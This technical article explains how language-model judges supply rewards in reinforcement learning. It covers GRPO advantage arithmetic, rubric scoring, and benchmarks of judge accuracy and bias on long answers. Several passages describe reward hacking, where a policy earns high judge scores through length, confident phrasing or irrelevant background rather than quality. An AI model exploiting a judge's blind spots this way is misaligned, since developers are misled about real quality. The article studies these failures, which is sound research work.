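# Language-model judges as training rewards: how reliable they are on long answers, and what happens when a model is optimised against them

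## How a judge model supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each one, and changes so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers run this stage after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and it produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. A short program can compute the reward for tasks like these, but not for a research report or a long medical answer, so developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to score those. The model being trained is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever picks the actions.

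The outcome of training then depends heavily on how well the judge's score tracks the quality of a long answer, and on whether the score still tracks quality after a training algorithm has spent a thousand steps raising it.

### What a program can check

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives two standard examples of rewards that need no judge. For a mathematics problem with a definite answer, the policy must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. For a LeetCode programming exercise, a compiler runs the submitted code against test cases. These checks take little computation and give the same result every time, and DeepSeek regards them as resistant to manipulation. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

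*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by explicit criteria, points out that a right-or-wrong reward does not measure the reasoning behind an answer, so a correct number reached by a bad argument gets the full reward.

A program can't mark a research report by comparing it with a reference answer, because two good reports on the same question may share hardly a sentence, cite different papers and hedge their conclusions differently. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference answer. The newsletter writer cameronrwolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these metrics agree poorly with human preferences because a text can differ from the reference and still be good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality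 of an open-ended medical or scientific answer depends on its factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. A program can confirm that a report stays under a word limit or that its links open, but it can't test whether the report is relevant. Such tasks are unverifiable only in the sense that no fixed rule can mark them, and individual claims in an answer can still be false.

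### The loop

In each round of training with a judge, the trainer draws a prompt, such as a request for a report on the evidence for a treatment. The policy writes several answers, which differ because the sampling is random. The judge scores each answer separately, using the prompt and a set of grading instructions. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more probable, and the next round starts with this slightly changed policy.

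Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt in this way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, sampled eight and trained for up to 1,200 steps. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model built to write research reports, which can think, call a search tool, cite what it finds and answer. The judge scores the finished report, so a search is rewarded only for what it adds to the text.

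The judge's score is the only information about quality in the training loop. The algorithm raises this score, which is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want. To learn whether quality has risen too, they need a gold measure, which is more trustworthy and kept out of training. It can come from known answers, human experts, or stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues train against one judge and evaluate with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Both apply the same criteria to the same answers, so any gap between the two rewards must come from the judges. They call the panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth, which seems right, since three judges can share a mistake. Liu and colleagues use a single large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their gold measure.

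Reward hacking means earning proxy reward through errors or gaps in the reward instead of through better answers. It requires no intent from the policy, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. If a judge overrates confident phrasing, the policy learns to use more of it. The problem is older than language-model judges. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recalls that researchers once trained text generators directly on word-overlap metrics and got disfluent text with excellent scores. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In ordinary answers, a judge's score and real quality tend to rise together, perhaps because careful writers both check their facts and organise their material well. But training searches for anything that raises the score, including combinations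 of features that no ordinary writer would produce, and in those cases the score can rise without any improvement in quality.

### One step of GRPO, with numbers

A score of 7 means little by itself. On an easy prompt the policy may usually get 9, and on a hard one it may usually get 3. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, supplies the comparison with an extra network, called a value model, that estimates the expected reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Gunjal, Liu, Mahmoud and their colleagues all use it. For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group with rewards $\mathbf{r}$, the advantage is

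$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge scores them 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 9. The mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32, or 4 per answer, so the standard deviation is 2. The advantages are −1.5 for the worst answer, −0.5 for the three that scored 4, zero for the two that scored 5, and +1 and +2 for the best two. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the top two answers more probable and every token in the bottom four less probable, while the two answers that scored 5 contribute nothing.

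If the judge instead gives 4.85, 4.95, 4.95, 4.95, 5, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the mean is still 5, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are the same as before. A lead of 0.2 points over the mean, which could easily be noise in the judge's scores, now affects training as much as a lead of 4 points did. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose answers get nearly the same score. This is awkward for a judge that can separate good reports from bad ones but not good ones from each other, because late in training most answers in a group will look alike.

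The advantage enters the full objective through a term for each token $t$ of each answer $i$:

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The algorithm averages these terms over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and maximises the result. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far in a single step. The term after the minus sign penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting model. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because they had seen no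 benefit from the penalty.

The most important detail for long answers is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, $A_i$. If a 3,000-token report scores well overall, training reinforces an invented citation in its second paragraph as much as the sound analysis around it. Averaging over each answer's tokens also means that a token in that report moves the policy a tenth as much as a token in a 300-token answer with the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gives finer guidance but needs a model that can grade the steps.

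### Forms the score can take

The reward traditionally comes from a scalar reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns from their choices to output one number per answer. Gunjal and colleagues note that this method needs large volumes of comparisons and that the resulting models tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and the habits of particular annotators. A prompted judge is a general language model with grading instructions. Developers who change their criteria for a good answer can edit the instructions instead of collecting new comparisons. The judge uses more compute at run time, however, because it often has to generate text where the scalar model outputs a number. A judge that has been fine-tuned for grading falls between the two. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on roughly 164,000 examples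 that gpt-oss-120b had scored.

The simplest thing to ask of a judge is a single score for the whole answer. Whole-number scores produce many ties, and a group in which every answer ties has no advantages at all. Liu and colleagues get round this by reading the probability $p(x)$ that the judge assigns to each possible score $x$ from 0 to 9 and taking the expected score,

$$s=\sum_x x\,p(x)$$

If the judge puts probability 0.5 on a 6, 0.3 on a 7 and 0.2 on an 8, the reward is 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 6.7. Another answer with 0.6 on a 6 and 0.4 on a 7 gets 6.4. A judge that gave only its most likely score would give both a 6. The method needs one judge call per answer and access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial service offers. GRPO can amplify small differences in reward, so the finer scores help only if they reflect real differences in quality.

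Judges can also compare answers two at a time. The reward of an answer $y_i$ is then the share of the other answers in its group that it beats:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j\right]$$

Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ judge calls, so eight answers need 28 calls and 16 need 120, whereas scoring each answer on its own takes 8 and 16. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, and judging each pair in both orders to correct for this doubles the number of calls. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues found training with a pairwise judge roughly six times slower, and they ran no larger experiments with it. The average training reward also doesn't show progress, because if the judge decides each pair once, the win rates in a group average exactly one half however good or bad the answers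 are. (Liu and colleagues give the average as zero, which holds only after GRPO has subtracted the mean.) They had to measure progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

Any of these forms can include a reference answer for the judge to check facts against. This matters most when the judge could not have answered the question itself. However, an expert or a stronger model has to write the reference, and a judge that relies on it heavily has the same problem as BLEU and ROUGE, because it marks down a good report for taking a different approach.

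Finally, the judge can give its verdict at once or write out its reasoning first. According to cameronrwolfe, writing an explanation before the score makes the score more accurate and easier to inspect. It also multiplies the computation. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained wrote on average 43 tokens of reasoning at the lowest setting and 982 at the highest. Runs with reasoning judges used four machines with eight A100 processors each for the policy and four more for the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Mahmoud and colleagues say that weak, cheap judges remain common in practice partly because more accurate ones are expensive.

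### A rubric, and one mistake in it

A rubric splits the verdict into a list of criteria for one particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and each has a weight. In the version Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight. With a single criterion, "the final answer matches the known solution", the formula turns into an ordinary verifiable reward, so one can regard rubrics as a generalisation of the boxed-answer check. The resemblance is a formal one. A program evaluates $c_j$ in the first case and a fallible judge in the second.

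Take a request for a report on whether a daily low dose of aspirin prevents first heart attacks in healthy older adults, and give it three criteria, with weights that Gunjal and colleagues attach to their labels "essential", "important" and "optional":

- the report states the size of the effect in randomised trials (1.0)
- it weighs that effect against the risk of bleeding (0.7)
- it names groups for whom the balance may differ (0.3)

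The weights add up to 2.0. Suppose the policy writes four reports. Report A covers bleeding and special groups but gives no figure for the trials, only that they "found a benefit". Its correct score is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. A judge that accepts the vague phrase as a statement of the effect size gives it 1.0. Suppose this judge scores the other three reports correctly.

| Report | Criteria it really meets | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the mistake | Advantage with the mistake |
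|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bleeding, groups | 0.50 | −0.27 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
| B | effect size, bleeding | 0.85 | +1.63 | 0.85 | +0.67 |
| C | effect size | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| D | bleeding | 0.35 | −1.09 | 0.35 | −1.25 |

One wrong credit has doubled A's reward, so the update now encourages A most strongly in the group instead of mildly discouraging it. The error also changes the advantages of the answers that the judge marked correctly. B, the best of the four, loses more than half its advantage, and the update pushes harder against C, even though C does give the effect size.

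When the judge wrongly credits criterion $j$, the reward rises by $w_j/\sum_j w_j$. With seven or eight criteria of equal weight, that is about 0.13, which may be enough to rank the wrong answer first in a group of otherwise similar answers.

Some criteria describe faults, and the natural thing is to give them negative weights. The formula above then misbehaves: with weights of 5 and −1, an answer that meets the first criterion and avoids the fault scores 5/4. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by phrasing faults positively ("avoids misinformation"). Mahmoud and colleagues write $g_k$ for the judge's mark and allow negative weights:

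$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer that avoids a fault now gets credit equal to that fault's weight, and the reward stays between 0 and 1. An empty answer has few faults, so it scores above zero on any rubric with negative weights.

If the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, 16 answers and an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt require 120 calls, as many as comparing every pair of answers. Implicit aggregation needs fewer calls because the judge sees the whole rubric and the answer together and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The developer also doesn't have to tune weights, but there is no record of how the answer scored on each criterion. *DR Tulu* attributes lower judge bias and more consistent scores between runs to concrete rubric items. That is plausible for a criterion like the effect size above, but less so for "the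 report is insightful".

### From human feedback to rubrics

Judge-model rewards grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gehrmann traces that method from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on game playing and robotics, through Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation, to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. In each case, researchers trained a reward model on people's preferences, then used it to train the policy.

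Later in 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which removed people from part of that chain. They wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, which is in effect a rubric that applies to every prompt. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the developers trained it on the revisions. In a second phase a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and those choices replaced human comparisons on harmlessness in training the reward model. The method is attractive, cameronrwolfe explains, because safety guidelines keep changing and rewriting a list of criteria is far quicker than collecting new preferences.

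*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) made the list specific to each prompt and used the resulting score directly as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. For each prompt, they gave a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) a reference answer and instructed it to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, Direct-Likert, the same judge gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

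The main result is a relative gain over that baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because the answers are checked against a key. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to produce answers that particular judge scores highly would also have had an advantage on HealthBench, though the physicians' criteria differed from those used in training.

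A further experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, helps to show where the gain comes from:

| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Single score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Single score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |

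Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses a single score given with a reference answer, but by their own figures the lead is 0.3 points. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by nearly eight points, and a rubric that drew on that answer added about four more. Much of a rubric's contribution appears to be expert knowledge that the judge would otherwise lack. In a separate comparison, importance labels made little difference, with rubrics scoring 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, and using a fixed generic list for all prompts also trained weaker policies than writing rubrics for each prompt.

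### What developers disclose

Developers' technical reports usually give the reward only a few paragraphs, but these show a change. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3's developers used rules wherever an answer could be checked and a trained reward model elsewhere. If a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing, it used only the question and the response. To reduce reward hacking, the developers included written reasoning in the reward model's training data. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports the same division for a medical model. Rules check diagnoses against textbooks and case histories, and a reward model trained on preference data reflecting expert judgement handles questions whose answers are uncertain.

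*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the scalar reward model. Rules and test cases still cover what is easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek prepares training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, with reinforcement learning training it to judge and write at the same time. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no error rate for the judge. Judges tend to favour their own output, a bias that cameronrwolfe lists among the standard ones, and a mistake would pass unnoticed if the model made it both when writing and when judging. But a judge that learns along with the policy does not fall behind it in ability, as a fixed one may.

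A single training run can also combine checkable and judged rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions outperformed using either alone. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on models that carry out tasks with tools, combines rules with rubrics and converts both kinds of reward into 0 or 1, which puts them on one scale but makes a false positive more harmful. If all eight answers to a hard prompt are bad and the judge fails them all, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge wrongly passes one, that mistake produces the whole update for the prompt. The mean reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the bad answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

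*AgentOmnia* identifies the judge's computation as a main bottleneck in training, and its developers now send each answer for scoring as soon as it is finished instead of waiting for the batch. They also found that the usual tests for choosing a judge, accuracy and mean absolute error, are inadequate because they can hide the failures that matter once optimisation begins. They therefore compare candidate judges on five measures of how faithfully each scores answers within a group.

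## Testing a judge on long answers

To test a judge, researchers collect answers that people have already marked, have the judge mark them without seeing the human verdicts, and measure how closely the two agree. This is called meta-evaluation, and most of it has used short answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier judge benchmarks whose average answer lengths range from 94 to 446 tokens. Research reports often run to 10,000 tokens or more.

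### Accuracy, rank correlation and kappa

Given a pair of answers, the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. If it scores each answer separately, the tester compares the two scores to get its verdict. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels.

A guessing judge gets 50% only when neither side can declare a tie. Suppose the experts always pick a winner, but a judge that gives whole-number scores ends up with equal scores on 30% of pairs. All of those count as errors. If it guesses on the rest, it gets half of the remaining 70% right, so chance is 35%. More generally, if the experts tie a share $t_h$ of pairs and the judge independently ties a share $t_j$, a judge that otherwise guesses agrees with them on

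$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t_h)(1-t_j)+t_h t_j$$

of the pairs.

Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of several answers to one prompt matches the experts' ordering. It runs from +1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. If the experts order four reports A, B, C, D and the judge orders them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. Kendall's version subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of matching ones and divides by the total, giving (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's version, which correlates the ranks themselves, gives 0.8. A judge that scores every report two points too high still gets +1, and this error does no harm in GRPO training because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. But GRPO does use the size of the gaps between scores, which rank correlation ignores.

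Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both markers kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them independently. If the answers in a rubric test meet 90% of the criteria and a judge passes everything, the judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of unmet criteria that it accepts, is 100%.

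The three measures can give very different impressions of the same judge. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports 79% agreement with human raters for its two best models, along with kappas between 0.34 and 0.44 and Spearman correlations between 0.50 and 0.62.

### The human yardstick

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which 50 people with graduate training, mostly in computing, compared ten pairs of machine-written research reports. They agreed with a GPT-5.5 judge on 68% of verdicts and with one another on 58%. Ten pairs is a small sample (the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 54% to 80%), but the judge was evidently no worse than a typical human marker. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) includes a human baseline in its test, comparing each judge's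 kappa with the kappa between its human annotators, which was 0.801.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on their expertise. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares markers who know the general area of a report with markers whose expertise closely matches its topic. The judge's scores correlated better with those of the generalists. A test that relies on generalists can therefore overstate how well a judge agrees with specialists.

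The markers also need to work independently of the judge. In the validation study in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and reasons for 254 rubric criteria and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. People who have just read a plausible explanation may accept a score they would not have given themselves, so this figure isn't comparable with the others here.

### LongJudgeBench

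The broadest test on long answers is LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues assembled from six datasets in Chinese and English. Its 1,966 answers average 9,250 tokens. The table gives accuracy for each dataset, averaged over all the judges tested.

| Dataset | The judge's task | Mean tokens per answer | No aid | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | score a research report | 18,013 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
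| RealDeepResearch | score a report with its tables and layout | 10,131 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SurGE, structure | rank four surveys of a scientific topic | 28,758 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| SurGE, content | rank the same surveys | 28,758 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | pick the better creative text | 3,509 | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| VerifyBench | decide whether a worked answer is correct | 3,053 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
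| MA | pick the more insightful medical review | 4,764 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The human verdicts behind these figures rest on different criteria. For DeepResearch Bench, three experts scored each report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed instructions, and agreed with each other 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues built RealDeepResearch themselves and had two annotators score each report on logical structure, presentation and bias. They did not ask the annotators for exhaustive fact-checking, so a judge could agree with the annotators perfectly and still miss invented findings.

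They tested seven models, one of them (Qwen3-32B) both with and without written reasoning before its verdict. The averages below leave out creative writing, which has no reference answers.

| Judge | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
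| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Chen and colleagues compare these results with a random baseline of 0.5, and several of the judges fall below it. That comparison is too harsh where ties count as errors. On DeepResearch Bench, unaided GPT-4o-mini matched the experts' preference on only 38% of pairs, yet its scores had a rank correlation of +0.28 with theirs, most likely because it gave many reports the same score. Failures also lower the figures. An answer that overflows the judge's context window counts as an error, and the four surveys in a SurGE prompt come to about 115,000 tokens without a reference or a rubric. A refusal to score also counts as an error, and some judges refused questions on criminal law.

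Even with that allowance, these are weak results for models that developers might well use to supply a reward. Some of the correlations are even negative. With a rubric, GPT-5.2's ranking of the SurGE surveys by content correlated −0.34 with the experts' ranking. However, the judges tested include no Claude or Gemini model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on short answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the two highest kappas on both MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, and JudgeBench, a set with objectively correct labels. It is hard to guess whether they would also lead on long reports, because rankings change a lot between tests. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

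Length alone doesn't explain the errors. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into quarters by length and tracked four of the stronger judges, without aids. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest quarter, on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts, and on the medical reviews there was no clear pattern. Differences between datasets don't consistently follow length either. The four judges averaged 0.69 on the structure of the SurGE surveys but 0.51 on the medical reviews, which are a sixth as long. One reason may be that each SurGE group contains a human-written survey and a crude machine-written one of about 2,000 tokens, which are fairly easy to tell apart.

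### What a reference or a rubric adds

Giving judges a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, but about three-quarters of that gain came from VerifyBench, where the human label records whether an answer matches the known solution. Qwen3-32B without reasoning scored 0.50 there when it had to solve the problem itself, and 0.79 when it was given the solution and only had to compare two results. That comparison is close to the boxed-answer check that a program performs on mathematics problems. On RealDeepResearch, a reference hardly changed the average.

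*RAVEL* (2026) reports a more favourable result for using references to judge long writing. The study compared a judge's preferences with ratings from 36 annotators with writing backgrounds, then removed parts of the judge's instructions one at a time. A high-quality reference mattered more than the rubric, adding 36% to agreement on one task. Perhaps the quality and closeness of the reference matter more for prose than for problems with one solution.

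Rubrics raised the LongJudgeBench average by less than three points, and almost all of that came from DeepResearch Bench. Losses on survey content and the medical reviews roughly cancelled out gains on RealDeepResearch and survey structure. A plausible explanation is that a rubric can show the judge what the experts were looking for but can't supply the medical knowledge needed to recognise an insightful review. On DeepResearch Bench, an unaided judge is asked for one overall score out of 10, with no indication of what should count, while the experts scored four named dimensions and combined them with weights.

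Six of the eight judges were less accurate when given both aids than when given a reference alone. With Qwen3-Max, accuracy on survey structure dropped from 0.82 to 0.50, though this may be partly because the extra material was added to an already long prompt.

A carefully tuned setup can produce much closer agreement. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 between its rubric-based scores and experts' assessments of 72 professional research reports from six systems, compared with an average of 0.49 for rubric judges on DeepResearch Bench. *DRBench Pro* tested three judge models and two marking scales against human-reviewed labels and kept the combination that agreed best, which probably raised the correlations. Rank correlation also rises when the reports differ more widely in quality, so the two benchmarks may not be equally hard for a judge.

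### Why long answers are hard to mark

A long report is harder to judge than a paragraph, which a reader can keep in mind all at once. The judge has to check that the report is well organised, that it covers several subtopics in reasonable depth, and that its conclusion agrees with figures from twenty pages earlier. A long report also contains many more claims. If five are false and the judge has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will catch all five only about a third of the time.

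The judge then has to weigh these merits against each other to give a single score. Experts disagree about whether a thorough but badly organised report deserves a higher score than a clear one that lacks detail.

Chen and colleagues describe two cases in which Qwen3-Max went badly wrong. In the first, a user asks how to simulate an external electric field on a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer is about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covers software syntax and other general matters, and only a few sentences address the orientation problem. The judge scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human markers gave it 5.87. In the second, a user asks about Streamable HTTP, a protocol from Anthropic. Most of the 14,000-token answer describes a different Anthropic streaming feature with a similar name. The judge gave it 8.85, and the human markers gave it 5.37.

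Both answers were long, orderly and full of relevant-looking background. This kind of error is worse in a reward than random noise, because a policy can always produce more background.

### Close calls between paragraphs and between stories

Judges also struggle with answers of a few hundred words if the candidates are similar in quality. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons for *LFQA-E*, covering 1,618 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from Chinese examinations. They deliberately paired human answers that had similar votes or marks, and model answers from two models of comparable strength. Two annotators compared each pair against an expert-checked reference and could call a tie.

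Every judge also had the reference. Three further annotators with doctorates matched the labels 79.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5, 60.9% for o1-mini and 52.6% for the word-overlap metric ROUGE. The best model judges therefore scored closer to ROUGE than to the annotators. A reference helps less here than on VerifyBench because the judge has to identify its key points and then look for them in two answers that may word them differently. Fan and colleagues read the faulty verdicts of o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and found that most of the errors were failures to identify the key points or to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material.

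The judges were particularly weak at recognising ties. GPT-4o did best of the seven models compared on this point, but it declared a tie on only 9% of the English pairs and 15% of the Chinese pairs that people had called equal. Leaving these pairs out raised its overall accuracy from 57.5% to 63.9%. In training, GRPO would amplify any difference between the scores a judge gave to equal answers.

Fiction has no reference answer, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' upvotes to decide which of two stories is better. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories, averaging 550 words, that people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same prompts. To make the votes more trustworthy, the researchers kept only pairs in which the votes differed by at least 25% and the more popular story had appeared later, so that it had not simply had longer to collect votes. They also balanced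 the lengths, since the preferred story had been the longer one in 65% of pairs. Upvotes still reflect humour, an author's reputation and the habits of one forum, and are not expert verdicts.

The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs, and the smallest open models on about 60%. Reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 43,827 similar pairs, scored 78%. But on five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly of edited or machine-written text, the best of these reward models scored between 47% and 67%. Fein and colleagues also had it choose the best and worst of 64 new machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best only 56% of the time. Specialised judges were also uneven on LFQA-E, where the 6-billion-parameter Auto-J beat GPT-5 in English with 66.8% but scored 51.9% in Chinese.

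These tests also give mixed support to the advice to let a judge reason before it gives its verdict. On LFQA-E, removing the written reasoning lowered accuracy for all five models tested in English, but the effects in Chinese were mixed. On LitBench, adding reasoning to a trained judge cut its accuracy from 78% to 72%, and on LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B did better without reasoning. Reasoning seems to help when there are facts to check, but less clearly on questions of taste.

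### Position, length and style

Zheng and colleagues popularised language-model judges in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences between pairs of answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 agreed with those preferences more than 80% of the time, but that early studies also found judges favouring answers because of their position or length. MT-Bench now hardly separates old judges from new ones. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and all scored between 79% and 85% on it, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 less than half a point apart, whereas the same models scored from 65% to 96% on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench, which correct for chance agreement, look much worse, at 0.38 to 0.51. That correction explains only some of the gap, because the accuracy figures leave out pairs that people called ties and the kappas apparently include them.

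Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in one slot. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first slot's share of wins was from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik tested five models on pairs of identical answers, for which "tie" was the right verdict, found a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and calls it negligible.

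Position bias is not negligible on long answers. Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, which means its two verdicts conflict. Random choice would do this half the time. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini did it on 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. On MT-Bench, where answers are shorter, GPT-4o-mini's position bias was under 5 points. The two measures differ, and pairs of similar quality leave more room for irrelevant cues, but low position bias on short answers clearly doesn't guarantee low bias on long ones.

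A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the human preference on 56% of the creative pairs, slightly less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but had the two largest position biases. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same contrast in a small study of weak judges.

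The evidence on length depends on the method. Across ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik instead took 50 answers and padded each to nearly three times its length, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one:

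| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

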